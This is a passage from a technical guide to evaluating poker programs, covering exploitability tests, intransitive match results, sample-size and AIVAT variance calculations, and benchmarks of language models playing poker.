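A best response can also be learned, because fixing the tested strategy turns the game into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for one player. Timbers and colleagues trained a network to guide a tree search that samples the opponent's hidden cards with the correct probabilities. Against random play, the search found 86% of the true exploitability in Leduc and 99% in no-limit hold'em with four actions, where LBR found 65%. Against a hold'em player who always calls, it found only 69%, while LBR found 99% because its assumption about future play was exactly right. Testers should run both attacks, since the larger result is the better bound. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, includes both kinds of test.

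Training an attacker also gives some idea of how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. However, an attacker may need more training to beat the strong program.

### Why match results can mislead

A strong opponent doesn't necessarily look for weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues trained a program for Leduc poker with a standard policy gradient method. A near-equilibrium strategy won 0.72 chips per game from it, but best responses would have won an average of 2.39. Measured by its average loss to best responses, the trained program was slightly worse than random play.

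Match results can also be intransitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This can happen with three simple programs for Kuhn poker:

| Program | Jack as player one | Queen facing a bet as player two |
|---|---|---|
| Folder | Never bets first | Folds |
| Bluffer | Always bets | Folds |
| Caller | Never bets first | Calls |

The programs otherwise play like player one and player two in the first section's comparison of honest and bluffing players. When they alternate seats, the bluffer beats the folder because its bluffs succeed, the caller beats the bluffer by catching those bluffs, and the folder beats the caller, which pays extra to see the folder's kings. Each wins by an average of 1/12 of a chip per hand. In a tournament with one copy of each program, all three tie. If a second copy of the caller enters, the folder wins, even though its strategy is unchanged.

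A ranking from matches therefore depends on who took part. Slumbot beat Act1 in the 2016 competition, even though LBR won more from Slumbot.

### How many hands a match needs

Luck is a bigger problem in no-limit hold'em than in most games because a single hand can cost a player's entire stack. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true margin m at the 95% confidence level, a match needs about

n = (2.8 × σ / m)²

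hands, where σ is the standard deviation of the result of one hand. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the confidence level, and 0.84, for the chance of detection.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, measured σ over a million hands in which a program played itself with stacks of 100 big blinds. It was 12.98 big blinds. Detecting a margin of 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand therefore takes

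(2.8 × 12.98 / 0.05)² ≈ 528,000 hands

Using 1.96 instead of 2.8 gives about 259,000 hands, but a program with exactly this margin would have only a 50% chance of a significant result. Halving the margin quadruples the number of hands needed.

AIVAT reduces the number of hands a test needs by removing luck that the tester can measure. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, player one averages −1 with a jack, −1/3 with a queen and +7/6 with a king, and −1/18 overall. AIVAT subtracts the value of the card she drew from her result and adds the overall average. This adds 17/18 to her result with a jack and 5/18 with a queen, and subtracts 22/18 with a king. The three cards are equally likely and the corrections add up to zero, so they don't change her expected result. The corrections would still add up to zero if the estimated values were wrong, but poor estimates remove less of the luck.

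AIVAT makes the same correction for later cards and for random choices by any player whose strategy the tester knows. It also averages the result over all the hands such a player could have held, since an opponent who couldn't see them would have acted the same way. In Burch and colleagues' no-limit test, correcting for the cards alone reduced σ from 12.98 to 10.65 big blinds. The full method reduced it to 4.05, so the required number of hands falls to

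(2.8 × 4.05 / 0.05)² ≈ 51,000

The value estimates must be fixed before the match. To show why, Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, fitted the estimates to the results of 10,000 hands from Pluribus's match against professionals. This made all 14 players appear to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other estimates, they could make the same player appear to have won or lost. They don't dispute the original result, in which Pluribus lost chips overall but came out ahead after a valid correction for luck. Giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates reduced the number of hands needed by up to 43%, but this can introduce bias.

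### What matches against people can show

Twenty games are enough to show a large advantage. If two players are equally strong and never draw, the chance that one of them wins by 15–5 or better is about 4%. Obscuro's 16–4 win at Fog of War chess and Ataraxos's 15 wins, one loss and four draws at Stratego are therefore good evidence that each program was stronger than its opponent at the time. But 16 wins out of 20 is consistent with a true winning rate anywhere from 56% to 94%. A smaller advantage is hard to detect in 20 games, because a program that wins 60% of its games would win 15 or more only about one time in eight.

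In poker, even 100,000 hands leave a margin of error of about 80 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which the variance-reduction method AIVAT lowers to about 25. Libratus won by 147 thousandths per hand over 120,000 hands, well outside either margin. Claudico lost by 91 over 80,000 hands, a result that Burch and colleagues note was on the edge of significance.

Playing more hands reduces the effect of luck, but a match still doesn't measure exploitability. A convincing win shows only that the program beat those players under those conditions, including the time allowed per move and the players' opportunities to study the program.

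### Scoring a language model's decisions

A win rate doesn't show which decisions were good. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) scored every decision made by three small language models: Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters). The models played Kuhn poker, Leduc and small versions of Goofspiel, Liar's Dice and Dark Hex against four kinds of opponent.

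At each decision, the model first chose an action. In a separate request that didn't mention this action, it then estimated the probability of each possible hidden state. Kingston and colleagues compared these beliefs with the correct ones for an opponent who plays a CFR+ equilibrium. They measured the error by total variation distance:

½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

where p and q are the two sets of probabilities. For example, if a bet in Kuhn poker means a jack 25% of the time and a king 75% of the time, a model that says 50% for each has an error of 0.25.

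The models' average errors were between 0.250 and 0.288. Assigning every possibility the same probability would have produced an error of about 0.35. Starting with the correct probabilities and never updating them would have produced 0.17 to 0.23, so the models did worse than a player who learned nothing from the play. Giving the models a summary and transcript of earlier hands increased their errors to between 0.30 and 0.36.

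The models chose a best response to their own stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random actions. In cases where a model's action usually depended on what it saw, Qwen exceeded chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, but OLMo was 4 points below chance.

This mismatch doesn't prove that the models ignored their beliefs. Only the request for beliefs described the opponent as unexploitable, so a model may have had a different opponent in mind when it chose an action. The scores also count a model as wrong when it correctly recognises that its opponent doesn't play an equilibrium.

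Some results depended on how the models chose their answers. In 16 of the 46 testable combinations of model, game and opponent, the model's actions never varied with the situation when it always gave its most probable answer. With a little randomness in the choice, this happened in five.

### How stronger language models play poker

The three models in that study are small and don't reason at length before answering, so their results are little guide to how the strongest models would play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* tested larger models over 5,000 hands each of two-player no-limit hold'em, using AIVAT. Their opponent was the commercial program that had beaten Slumbot by 194 thousandths of a big blind per hand. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) later tested newer models against the same program, with and without help from rules written by expert players. The table gives the results in thousandths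 of a big blind per hand.

| Model | Standard prompt | With expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −1,362 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 | −80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 | −87 |
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −160 | – |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | −132 | −57 |

Always folding scored −646. The best models have gone from doing much worse than that to losing less than Slumbot did, although the difference between Slumbot and GPT-5.5 with the standard prompt could be due to chance. Labs have released stronger models since these tests in the first half of 2026, so language models may now do better than the table shows.

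Some losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got the suits wrong in about 2% of its hands. Claude Opus 4.6 once held three fours but described its hand as a king and queen with no pair. In PokerSkill, ordinary software identifies the hand and the betting pattern, selects the relevant advice and limits the model to reasonable actions. The gain for GPT-5.5 is fairly clear, but the gain for Opus 4.7 is less certain because its result with rules has an uncertainty of 64. The rules draw on years of studying solvers' strategies, so the scores measure the model and the expert advice together.

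These scores also don't account for an important mistake: choosing reasonable actions too often or too rarely. The benchmark's program can't punish this because it doesn't adapt to its opponents. GPT-5.3, for example, re-raised before the flop only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could fold to those re-raises. Each model's loss is therefore only an estimate of a lower bound on its exploitability.

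*PokerBench* tests language models on 11,000 selected poker situations, which makes mistakes easier to locate but doesn't test a whole strategy. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes poker contests between models, which can rank the entrants but can't measure how far their strategies are from equilibrium. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* benchmark found no single dominant model.

### Symptoms and likely causes

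| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The average exploitability of two strategies is negative | An error in the best response, such as a wrong sign or reach probability | Random play in Kuhn poker should score 11/24 |
| Exploitability is low in the simplified game, but LBR wins heavily in the full game | Grouped hands or unfamiliar bet sizes | Limit LBR to bets the program knows; if it still wins, suspect the grouping |
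| LBR wins less when it has more bet sizes | It bets too much too early | Make it check or call in the first rounds |
| LBR loses, but a learned best response wins | LBR's assumption about later play doesn't suit this opponent | Use the larger result as the bound |
| A new version beats the previous one but loses to an older one | Intransitive results | Test against a varied pool and measure exploitability |
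| The winner changes when the match is repeated | Too few hands | Calculate the required number before playing |
| AIVAT and the raw results differ by far more than luck can explain | Wrong action probabilities, or values fitted to the match | Recompute with values fixed in advance |
| A program starts losing to people who have studied it | They may have found a weakness | Train a best response on the situations where it loses |
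| A language model chooses the same action with every card | It misreads the situation, or the settings remove all randomness | Ask it to state its cards, and repeat the test with some randomness |
| A language model's beliefs are accurate but its actions are poor | It doesn't use its beliefs, or the two prompts describe different opponents | Use the same description of the opponent in both |
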